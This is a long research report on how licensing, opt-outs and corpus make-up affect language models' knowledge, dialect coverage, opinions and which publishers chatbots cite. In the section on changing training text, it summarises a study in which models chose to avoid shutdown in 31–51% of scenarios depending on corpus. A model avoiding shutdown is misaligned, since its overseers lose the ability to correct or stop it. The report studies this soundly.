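The gains of 1.6 and 2.4 points after the longer run are modest. Fan and colleagues found that gaps across the Pinocchio questions overall became less prominent with more training, so the growth in these two columns could be partly luck. The medical sites on their list also supplied far more text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science. The experiment therefore can't separate the importance of the subject from the amount of text.

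### Why losing the newspapers changed so little

Fan and colleagues then tested what would happen if the whole news industry refused. They deleted the text of 1,158 news publishers from the reduced collection, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. A model trained on the rest scored almost the same on the general tests. It did no worse on questions about facts that change over time or about American political claims, where newspapers should help most.

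They attribute this to other sites repeating what newspapers publish. They searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a page from The New York Times. Such documents made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the reduced one, so they were still three-quarters as common without the newspaper's own pages. Two of the sites, neither of which blocked crawlers, were a personal blog that had copied an article about a Google quantum computing laboratory and the entertainment site Unilad, which had quoted an opinion piece at length.

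Sites that block crawlers can also be republishers. One of them, the news site Medical Xpress, had republished material from Stanford University and AP, and copies survived elsewhere. For this site, 91% of the overlap remained.

Even without copying, a fact is likely to stay in the training data if several independent sources report it, as in the earlier example of randomly licensed sources. If all the newspapers in a region refuse to license their articles, Wikipedia, blogs and official websites will usually still have the result of a national election.

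This also makes opting out less effective as a form of control. A newspaper that blocks every crawler can keep its own pages out of a corpus, but its reporting may still get in through someone else's copy.

### What small models and these tests can miss

Fan and colleagues tested for the loss of knowledge specific to The New York Times by writing 1,000 multiple-choice questions from its articles, with the help of another language model. The model trained on all the data answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for the model trained without sites that opted out and 27.3% for the one trained without any of the listed news publishers. They conclude that models lose some specific knowledge when developers respect opt-outs.

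The figures are weak support for that. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so even the best of the three barely knew the material. The gap between the first two models is 14 questions out of 1,000. If a model's true success rate is 28%, chance alone gives a test of this length a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{1000}} \approx 1.4\%$$

A gap of 1.4 points between two such scores could therefore easily be due to chance. More training helped at least as much as the newspaper did. After training on 1.7 trillion tokens that excluded refusing sites, the model answered 30.2% of the questions correctly.

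Much larger models have the opposite problem, because they can score well without the articles. DeepSeek-R1, which had written the questions, answered 91.7% of them correctly without seeing the articles and 99.0% when given the relevant one. Access to the newspaper could therefore raise its score by only about seven points. The score without the articles doesn't show whether the model trained on them, learned the facts elsewhere or ruled out the wrong options.

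The general tests have another limitation. Three of Pinocchio's categories draw their questions from Wikipedia, so they cover facts that at least one very widely copied source has recorded. A question about a village council would hardly ever appear. Suppose a model answers 60% of a four-option test correctly, then loses everything it knew about a subject that makes up 1% of the questions. It now guesses those and gets 25% of them right. Its overall score falls by only

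$$0.01 \times (60 - 25) = 0.35 \text{ points}$$

which is less than the random variation between training runs. A total loss for the people of one region could look like no loss at all.

Larger models memorise more readily, so they lose more when a source is removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models whose sizes ranged over a factor of about a hundred, and found that the effect grew with model size. In the largest models, filtering slowed progress on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

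Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical content from training data wherever it occurred, including single tokens within otherwise ordinary documents. An opt-out removes only particular sites, leaving nurses' blogs, patients' forums and encyclopedias in place. Rathi and Radford's result is therefore closer to what would happen if everyone who writes about medicine withheld their work at once. Together with Fan's experiment, it suggests that a model loses little knowledge of a subject when some sources on it are removed, but a great deal when all of them are. Nobody has yet measured what share of the sources must be removed before the loss becomes serious in a model as large as the ones people use.

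### Refusals in other languages

Fan and several of her colleagues also worked on Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers applied the same retroactive rule to web text in 1,811 languages. They checked the robots.txt files of the million largest English-language sites and the million largest sites in other languages.

| Web text | Before removing refusing sites | After | Loss |
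|---|---|---|---|
| English (educational pages) | 4.9 trillion tokens | 4.5 trillion | About 8% |
| All other languages | 47 trillion tokens | 45 trillion | About 4% |

The losses outside English were mainly in European languages that have plenty of text. The earlier invented example had the same pattern, with large publishers reserving more of their work and small ones gaining share, but the real effect is much weaker. In a corpus split evenly between English and everything else, losing 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest would reduce English's share from 50% to 49%.

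Languages differ far more in how much text exists than in how often publishers opt out. The multilingual collection behind Apertus has about 43 million documents in Danish and 21 million in Hindi, although Danish has about six million speakers and Hindi has hundreds of millions. No change to opt-outs could correct an imbalance that large. Publishers in smaller languages may also refuse less often because they have never heard of AI crawlers, not because they are happy to be copied.

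How a developer treats a missing robots.txt file could matter more to such publishers. Apertus's developers kept text from sites whose robots.txt file they couldn't find. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a stricter rule for another multilingual model, whose developers dropped web pages if the site blocked Common Crawl's crawler or had no robots.txt file. A village newspaper that never created the file would be available to Apertus but excluded from Lucie's web text, though its owner had made no decision about either.

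### Norway's test with books and newspapers

Fan's experiment used pages that a crawler had already copied and did not test books and paid archives, which many licences add. The best evidence on those comes from Norway, where publishers' organisations complained to the government in late 2023 about the use of their works. The culture ministry wanted evidence for a possible compensation scheme, and the National Library ran the Mímir project with two universities to provide it.

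The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues built two corpora with the rightsholders' consent. The base corpus had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, code, and older or openly available books and newspapers. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including 27 billion from copyrighted books and newspapers.

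They trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters. Four were core models. For each corpus, they trained one from scratch and one starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Nine more were versions of the base model, each trained further on one type of copyrighted text. The last four were the core models after further training on nearly 5,000 written instructions.

The team tested every model on 28 tasks, grouped them into nine skills and put each skill on a scale from 0 to 100.

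| Skill | Base, from nothing | Extended, from nothing | Base, from Mistral | Extended, from Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in reviews | 69.5 | 77.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Norwegian grammar and idiom | 38.3 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
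| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| *Total* | *414.0* | *441.8* | *480.3* | *483.0* |

For models trained from scratch, the extended corpus raised the total score by 6.7%. Sentiment, grammar and summarising accounted for 91% of that gain, while world knowledge rose by only 2.3 points. The models seem to have learned more about writing Norwegian than about the world from the copyrighted text, although questions about particular Norwegian books or local events might have shown a larger gain in knowledge.

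The copyrighted text may not account for all of the gain. The extended corpus had 42 billion more words than the base corpus, but about 15 billion of those came from web pages, code and other free material, which De la Rosa and colleagues added to keep the balance between languages.

For models that started from Mistral, the extended corpus raised the total by only 0.6%, and world knowledge fell slightly. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model that has already seen a great deal of text may gain little from more, whatever its quality, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included similar material. If the second explanation is right, both models in the comparison had been trained on such text.

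Before any Norwegian training, Mistral scored 58.9 for world knowledge, higher than any of the 17 models, but only 31.5 for Norwegian grammar and idiom. These scores support the view that the two kinds of learning come from different sources, since a model can learn from English text that Paris is the capital of France but can't learn Norwegian idioms from it.

Instruction tuning also narrowed the gap, from 6.7% to 2.9% for the models trained from scratch. The advantage of the copyrighted text may therefore be smaller in a finished chatbot than in the base models.

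#### Non-fiction, fiction and translations

The nine models that continued from the base model were each trained for 10,000 more steps on the text in their row. Their results show which kinds of text helped.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Total score | Change from base | Grammar and idiom | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% | 54.5 | 41.9 |
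| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% | 58.2 | 41.6 |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | 436.8 | +5.5% | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% | 52.1 | 41.5 |
| Books written in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% | 53.0 | 41.6 |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% | 52.5 | 41.1 |
| All books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% | 51.7 | 41.5 |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% | 43.6 | 41.0 |
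| Fiction | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% | 41.2 | 39.7 |

Newspapers had a large effect for their size. On their own, they raised the score for grammar and idiom by about 20 points and the score for translation by 11. They raised the score for world knowledge by only half a point, which agrees with Fan's finding that news is easy to replace as a source of facts. In Norwegian, newspapers seem harder to replace as examples of carefully edited prose.

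The base model never got the 10,000 extra steps, so part of each gain could come from training for longer. Comparisons between rows are fairer, but the sets differed in size. Fiction and translated books were the two smallest, and every model trained for the same number of steps, so the fiction model went through its set more than twice as often as the non-fiction model did. That repetition, rather than anything about novels, could have caused some of the harm. Newspapers were also a fairly small set and did best, so size can't be the whole explanation.

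Despite its poor total, fiction improved four of the nine skills: sentiment, common sense, grammar and variety. Its variety score was the highest of any model. Scores for summarising and reading comprehension fell, but they fell for all nine of these models, including those trained on non-fiction. The tasks did not cover creative writing or understanding a plot, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that do. A collecting society that used this total to pay for measured contributions would pay novelists nothing, because it would be measuring their novels by tasks such as translation and summarising.

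The comparison between original and translated books is similarly uncertain. A model trained with books written in Norwegian scored 9.4 points higher on grammar and idiom than one trained with translations, which could be because translated prose keeps traces of the source language. But the original books contained nearly three times as many words. Many of the translated books may also be novels, in which case the two weakest rows are partly based on the same text.

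At the end of the project, after seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, even though an older agreement covered the newspapers' inclusion in the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. Removing one newspaper group's text can evidently be harmless in Norwegian too, as long as plenty of similar text remains.

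### Where a licence adds most

The English and Norwegian experiments differ most in how much text was removed or added. Refusals removed 8% of an English collection that was already far larger than the training run needed. Norway's copyrighted books and newspapers enlarged the whole base corpus, which included English and code, by 68%. A licence for a national library's holdings can therefore change a model for a small language in a way that a licence with one more English newspaper probably can't. The gain will be smaller for a developer that starts from a strong multilingual model, as the Mistral results show, but the licensed text may still affect how natural the model's prose sounds.

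In specialist fields, the case for licensing depends on how much of the knowledge appears only in text that its owners withhold from training. Medicine showed the clearest loss in Fan's experiment, even though free encyclopedias and open-access papers cover much of it. The loss could be larger for a trade whose manuals exist only in a publisher's paid archive, but Fan and colleagues couldn't measure that by deleting web pages, because the manuals were never on the open web.

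The experiments provide the least evidence about facts that appear in only one or two places. If only one newspaper reported a council decision, a model trained without that newspaper can't learn the decision from another source, and general tests won't reveal the gap. Researchers could test this directly by choosing 1,000 facts that appear in a single local newspaper, confirming that no other document in the corpus contains them, and training large models with and without the newspaper. If the model trained with the newspaper answered questions about those facts no better than the other, the newspaper would have added little knowledge even where it had no substitute, perhaps because models seldom retain facts that appear only once in training. The developer would then need to repeat the articles in training or let the chatbot look them up.

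## What corpus make-up does to dialect, opinions and values

In the Norwegian experiment, copyrighted newspapers improved a model's grammar far more than its knowledge. Many people who worry about whose text gets licensed care more about opinions and values than about grammar or knowledge. They often treat three claims as one: that a group's language is missing from the corpus, that its opinions are missing, and that the finished model's judgments reflect somebody else's values.

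A group's dialect, opinions and values can each be represented without the others. A Black columnist in Atlanta may write about policing in the same standard English as her colleagues, so a corpus can contain her opinions but not the dialect she speaks at home. Rap lyrics contain the dialect but little about tax policy. A model that learned from both may still answer questions about policing however its developer later trained it to.

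### African American Language in open corpora

African American Language (AAL), which many but not all Black Americans speak, is a variety of English with its own grammar. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for AAL in 12 openly available corpora, using a program that classifies documents by their wording.

The program labelled 0.18% of documents as AAL in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered crawl, and 0.07% in C4, a widely used web corpus. It labelled 0.007%, or one document in about 15,000, in the first version of RedPajama, and one in about 110,000 in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages that Fan and colleagues used to test opt-outs. Their experiment could hardly have shown how opt-outs affect AAL, because the collection contained almost none.

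Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the texts the program had picked out of C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts it had picked with the least confidence, but in only 23% of those it had picked with the most. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If the 45% rate held for all the texts the program picked, AAL's share of C4 would fall from 0.07% to about 0.03%.

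Of the texts that did have AAL features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't look human-written, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. At least 12% of the documents the program had labelled as AAL shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The readers also marked about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed with each other on this no more often than chance. Their judgements about native speakers were much more consistent.

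Filtering makes the shortage of African American Language (AAL) in training data worse. The C4 corpus excludes every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. This removed 37% of the AAL documents but less than 8% of all documents, by Deas and colleagues' counts. Of the 16 automated filters they tested for language, toxicity and quality, 13 were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAL. Most of the filters treated transcripts of ordinary conversation better than tweets or lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

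Licences with newspapers and book publishers would add little everyday AAL, because their editors mostly print standard English. A developer that wanted more of it would have to look for oral history collections or recorded interviews, and stop its filters from removing them. It might want the dialect only to help its model understand people who use it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

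### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Researchers usually test for missing opinions by giving a model opinion poll questions. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of groups of Americans in Pew Research Center surveys. Durmus and colleagues did the same for countries, using 2,556 questions that *SimBench* (2025) traces to the World Values Survey and Pew's global polls.

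A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \left| p_{\text{group}}(a) - p_{\text{model}}(a) \right|$$

Suppose a group splits 40/30/20/10 percent over four answers and the model splits 60/20/15/5. The model picks the first answer 20 points more often than the group does, and the other three 10, 5 and 5 points less often. A fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the group, so the distance is 0.20.

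The result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. They can repeatedly ask a model to answer as a member of a group and count the answers, or ask it directly what percentage of the group would choose each option. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with 59 Pew questions about the economy, for the American public as a whole and for six groups, including Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

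They also compared each model before and after post-training. In post-training, developers take a model already trained on the corpus and train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers to make it a useful assistant.

| Model | Answering as a person: before post-training | After | Estimating percentages: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
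| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Giving every option the same percentage would score 0.271, where lower is better. After post-training, all three models scored worse than that when they answered as people, because their answers became too alike. They also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their true size, whereas before post-training they had shrunk them to about 70%. But two of the three got better at estimating percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 0.142.

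The same distinction probably explains why two newer results differ so much. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered eight questions as 640 invented people. Their answers were 23 to 31 points from the real population's, and no model got the direction right for more than 51 of 110 group differences. GPT-6 Sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 mini. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 gave percentages instead. They got the direction right for 79–83% of 382 real group differences, with half credit when the model gave a group the national figure.

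These models have therefore learned the opinions of many large groups, even if they rarely express them. This may be less true of groups that pollsters seldom reach. A model could estimate Republicans' opinions from news reports about polls even if it had learned from little that Republicans wrote, but few such reports cover Hmong farmers in Wisconsin. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Replacing a respondent's whole demographic description changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and descriptions by race worked worst.

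### Whether models agree with their corpora

Surveys can show that a model's opinions differ from a group's, but not that the corpus caused the difference. Two research teams have compared models directly with the text they learned from.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared eight chatbots' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, with five corpora and with the opinions of surveyed Americans. A language model rated how far each document about a case in the corpora supported the ruling. For two versions of the Olmo model, whose corpus is public, answers correlated with the corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the chatbots showed no significant correlation with the survey respondents' opinions. The comparison was less clear for Llama 3 70B, whose answers correlated at 0.53 with a corpus similar to its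 own and at 0.48 with the opinions of surveyed Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from the data behind three model families. Most documents had no political leaning. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning ones in the pre-training corpora, and 4.5 and 6.3 in two sets of post-training data. The researchers also compared the data's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. The average correlation was 0.88, and for Olmo 3 it was already above 0.9 before post-training.

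That figure is striking, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer changed its corpus. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. Agreement between the corpora is also high, at 0.96, so a model's answers might match a rival's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

### Changing the training text

Researchers can establish whether training text affects a model's answers by changing the text and measuring the answers afterwards. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained copies of the model further, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Each copy then went through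 ordinary post-training in English.

The researchers asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

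Such text is common in real training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of this material in the corpus.

Commercial models answer as one would expect if they had learned from state media. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Messing, a co-author, extended the comparison to 38 countries using models from 2026. The less press freedom a country had, the more pro-government the answers in its own language were compared with those in English, with a correlation of −0.89.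 State media may not be the only reason, since people in those countries may also be afraid to criticise the government online.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch, which gives better control over what the models learn. They added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. Then they gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The study was about how AI systems behave, so its results are only indirect evidence about political or moral opinions.

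The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding the stories of good behaviour lowered the rate to 9%, and adding the stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%. Removing most text about AI lowered it from 45% to 31%. The effect of the good stories carried over to scenarios left out of the added documents, but the effect of the bad stories did not.

Adding 1% to a corpus can therefore change a model's choices a great deal if all of that text supports the same view. The researchers wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in the main test. A newspaper archive is much less concentrated, because it covers thousands of subjects and contains opposing views on many of them.

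### When post-training decides

The make-up of a training corpus may matter little for a model's values if developers later determine what it says about contested subjects. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' positions on 11 subjects through post-training, which begins by teaching a model to imitate example answers. When this stage used a set of real chatbot conversations, one small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on a different set became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

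The neutral answers in that conversation set came from GPT-3.5, so the new model learned its caution from an older chatbot, not from publishers. A training stage like this can have a large effect with little text. Ceron and colleagues put Olmo 3's example answers at 3 gigabytes and its main corpus at about 4,000.

In a later stage, developers reward the answers that people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues found that this usually changed the models' positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express much the same values. With answers that clearly differed, the effect could be much larger. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result for this kind of training:

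$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\beta r}$$

Here *r* is the reward for an answer and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a model can express one of two opinions, and the rewards multiply the odds of the favoured one by 20.

| Share of answers with the favoured opinion before | Share after |
|---|---|
| 30% | 90% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
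| 0% | 0% |

If the rewards penalized an opinion just as strongly, it would fall from 30% to 2%. Post-training can easily outweigh a moderate difference in how often the corpus expresses an opinion. But the starting point matters for rare opinions, and rewards can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives.

Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice versus loyalty to the group. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, topics the training had left out. With more training, they became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Some extra training in telling the two sides apart restored much of this ability. Commercial developers train for many aims at once, so their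 models may lose less of it. Still, post-training could make a viewpoint hard to draw out even if a publisher's licence had brought it into the corpus.

Developers also write rules for how their models should handle contested subjects, and they can change a model's instructions without retraining it. Licensing the training data would not prevent such changes. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI admitted a change to the software behind its Grok chatbot had steered answers towards a particular political topic.

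#### What survives post-training

Some of the corpus's influence survives post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained on extra stories of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25. However, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, so post-training can also reverse an effect of the corpus.

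*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text meant to teach certain values from the start of training. Before post-training, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a gap that could be chance. A clear difference appeared only after both models had gone through post-training designed to bring the values out. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models learn from the corpus to distinguish moral ideas such as authority and loyalty, and that post-training strengthens or weakens those distinctions but does not create them.

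Comparisons of finished models can't separate the influence of the corpus from that of post-training. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) shows that models' judgements of political figures vary with the developer's region and the language of the question. Chinese and American developers differ in both their corpora and their post-training, so either could be the cause. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that more capable models differ more from a representative human sample in their moral judgements, but more capable models usually get more pretraining and more post-training.

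Post-training probably matters most on subjects it covers directly, such as abortion or immigration in English. The corpus has more influence where post-training covers little. In Waight and colleagues' model copies, opinions about China persisted after post-training in English and showed most clearly when the questions were in Chinese.

### From a licence to a model's values

None of these experiments varied licences. Their results apply to licensing only if a licence changes the corpus about as much as the researchers did, which is unlikely for English. In a ten-trillion-word corpus, matching the 1% that Tice and colleagues added would take a hundred newspaper archives of a billion words each. At an ordinary sampling weight, a single contract would probably change a large chatbot's political answers too little to measure.

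In languages with less text, one kind of publisher can supply a much larger share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often make their articles free to read, while independent newspapers charge readers or, like The New York Times, sue AI companies. If state media supplied 17.8% of a language's text and independent newspapers supplied 20%, the newspapers' withdrawal would raise the state's share to about 22%, assuming nobody else had copied their articles. A licence with the newspapers would bring it back down. This is the most plausible way for licensing to affect a model's political answers, but none of these studies measured it.

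The National Library of Norway could run an inexpensive first test by putting questions from Norwegian opinion polls to the models from its earlier experiment. If the models trained with copyrighted text answered differently from those trained without it, that would show that such text affects the opinions models express, but not that the choice of publishers does.

To test that, researchers would need to train models on the same web text plus one of two additions of equal size, either text from publishers that have signed AI contracts or text from a random sample of all publishers in the same language. Every model would then get the same post-training. Before and after post-training, the researchers would have the models answer poll questions as a person would and estimate the percentage of people giving each answer, then compare the results with polls of each group. They should also test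 how well the models understand dialects, since the added text could contain a group's opinions without its dialect.

Two models trained on identical text can give slightly different answers, so one model of each kind wouldn't be enough. If such models typically differ by 2 points, researchers would need about 16 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point effect. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each of their models, so 32 models would take 640,000 hours, or about $1.3 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Adding the publishers' text only in the last tenth of training would cut most of the cost, because all the models could share the first nine-tenths. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, text added only at that stage had most of the effect of text added throughout. However, articles added late may influence a model more than they would if a developer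 mixed them in from the beginning.

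## Whether licensed publishers appear more often in answers

The effects of a licensing contract should be easier to see in retrieval than in training, because a chatbot that looks up articles usually links to them, so researchers can count how often each newspaper appears. OpenAI's partners appear unusually often in ChatGPT's answers, most clearly in Germany. Nobody has yet shown how much of this the contracts cause.

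### How a deal could lead to more links

A link in an answer is evidence that the system looked up a page, but not that the model trained on it. OpenAI's *Global news partnerships* describes AP as contributing to the training of OpenAI's models, and *Introducing ChatGPT search* lists AP among the company's partners. ChatGPT could link to an AP story whether or not AP's archive was in the training data.

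Chatbots rely mainly on retrieval to answer questions about recent news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about events that happened after their training ended. The chatbots in one comparison answered 89–97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with web search on and 51–61% with it off.

Training can still influence which pages a chatbot looks up. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that ChatGPT adds familiar brand names to its searches and favors familiar websites. They studied questions about internet providers and business software, but a newspaper that appears often in training data might benefit in the same way. A high count of links therefore neither proves nor rules out an effect on training.

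When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search function in 2024, it said the function drew on outside search companies and on content that partners supplied directly (The Star, *OpenAI adds new search function to ChatGPT*, 2024). OpenAI also said partners would get more control over how their work appeared but no automatic priority (The Verge Today, 2024).

Even without priority in ranking, a partner could gain by giving ChatGPT more text. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 17% of search extracts from pages ChatGPT cited were at least 500 characters long, compared with under 2% of extracts from pages it found but didn't cite. Longer extracts may not be the cause of the citations, but if they are, a publisher whose contract allows long extracts would get more links even under a ranking rule that treats all publishers alike.

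### The Guardian and the BBC in British answers

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and examined more than 2,500 links. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian, an OpenAI partner, as a source for 58% of its answers and the BBC, which blocks AI crawlers, for none.

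The Guardian's lead in ChatGPT's answers may not be an effect of its contract with OpenAI. The Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, appearing in 53% of answers, and the contract can't explain that. With 100 queries, the five-point gap between the two chatbots could easily be chance. The Guardian even had a larger share of Gemini's links to publishers (37%) than of ChatGPT's (27%), according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*.

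Other British papers also fit the licensing explanation poorly. The Independent was ChatGPT's third most-used news source, though it wasn't on OpenAI's 2024 list of search partners. The Sun appeared in only 1% of answers, though its owner, News Corp, has one of OpenAI's most expensive contracts.

The evidence that blocking matters is much stronger, because the BBC disappeared only from the tools where its block took effect. Publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini without losing their place in Google's search results, but at the time of the test they couldn't do the same for AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above those results. The BBC was missing from Gemini but appeared in 52.5% of the AI Overviews. Perplexity used it in 36% of answers despite the block. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, while Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has asked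 its outside suppliers to do the same.

Suzgun and colleagues' study shows how little the loss of one source may affect the answers. They wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reporting in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026, and recorded which sites each chatbot cited and whether it found the original article. Two versions of Gemini got 95.6% and 93.7% right, and GPT-5 got 85.0%. If Gemini still wasn't using BBC pages, it must have found most of the same facts elsewhere. (One of the two Gemini versions had also written the questions, which may have helped it.)

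Suzgun and colleagues warn that a developer with better access to the BBC's pages has a built-in advantage on such questions. Differences in how often chatbots cite the BBC could therefore come from permissions rather than any judgement of its journalism. Licensing deals also cannot explain the study's most lopsided result, which is that chatbots asked questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Their accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

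### Axel Springer in German answers

The German study *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* provides better evidence of a licensing effect. Over five weeks, Tim Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research examined more than 24,000 answers that ChatGPT gave to news questions through its website and its programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to the model.

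The Decoder reports that Welt and Bild, two newspaper sites owned by OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, received about 13% of all references on the website but 2% in the API. Welt was the most-cited source on the website and Bild the fifth, but they ranked 61st and 158th in the API.

Well-known outlets in general appeared more often on the website than in the API, so some of this difference has nothing to do with Springer. Public broadcasters, which aren't on OpenAI's list of partners, made up 34.6% of sources on the website and 12.2% in the API. That is a 2.8-fold difference, compared with about 6.5-fold for Springer. If familiarity raised both groups' shares by the same factor, the Springer titles' share on the website was still more than twice what familiarity alone would predict.

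That calculation assumes that the API differs from ChatGPT only in lacking the deals, but the two differ in many other ways. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared their answers to product questions and found that 60.9% of the pairs had no source website in common. For Gemini's two versions, the figure was 43.4%. ChatGPT's website drew more on editorial and review sites, and the API more on manufacturers. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's API and Google Search together turned up only about a quarter of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited.

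Comparing ChatGPT with its rivals avoids the API. *The new gatekeepers*, by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, describes a study in which the German think tank Agora put 675 prompts about current affairs to five systems. ChatGPT cited Welt more often than its next nine most-used sources combined. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Tagesschau most, Claude cited ZDFheute most, and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk most. All three outlets belong to public broadcasters, whose articles are free to read.

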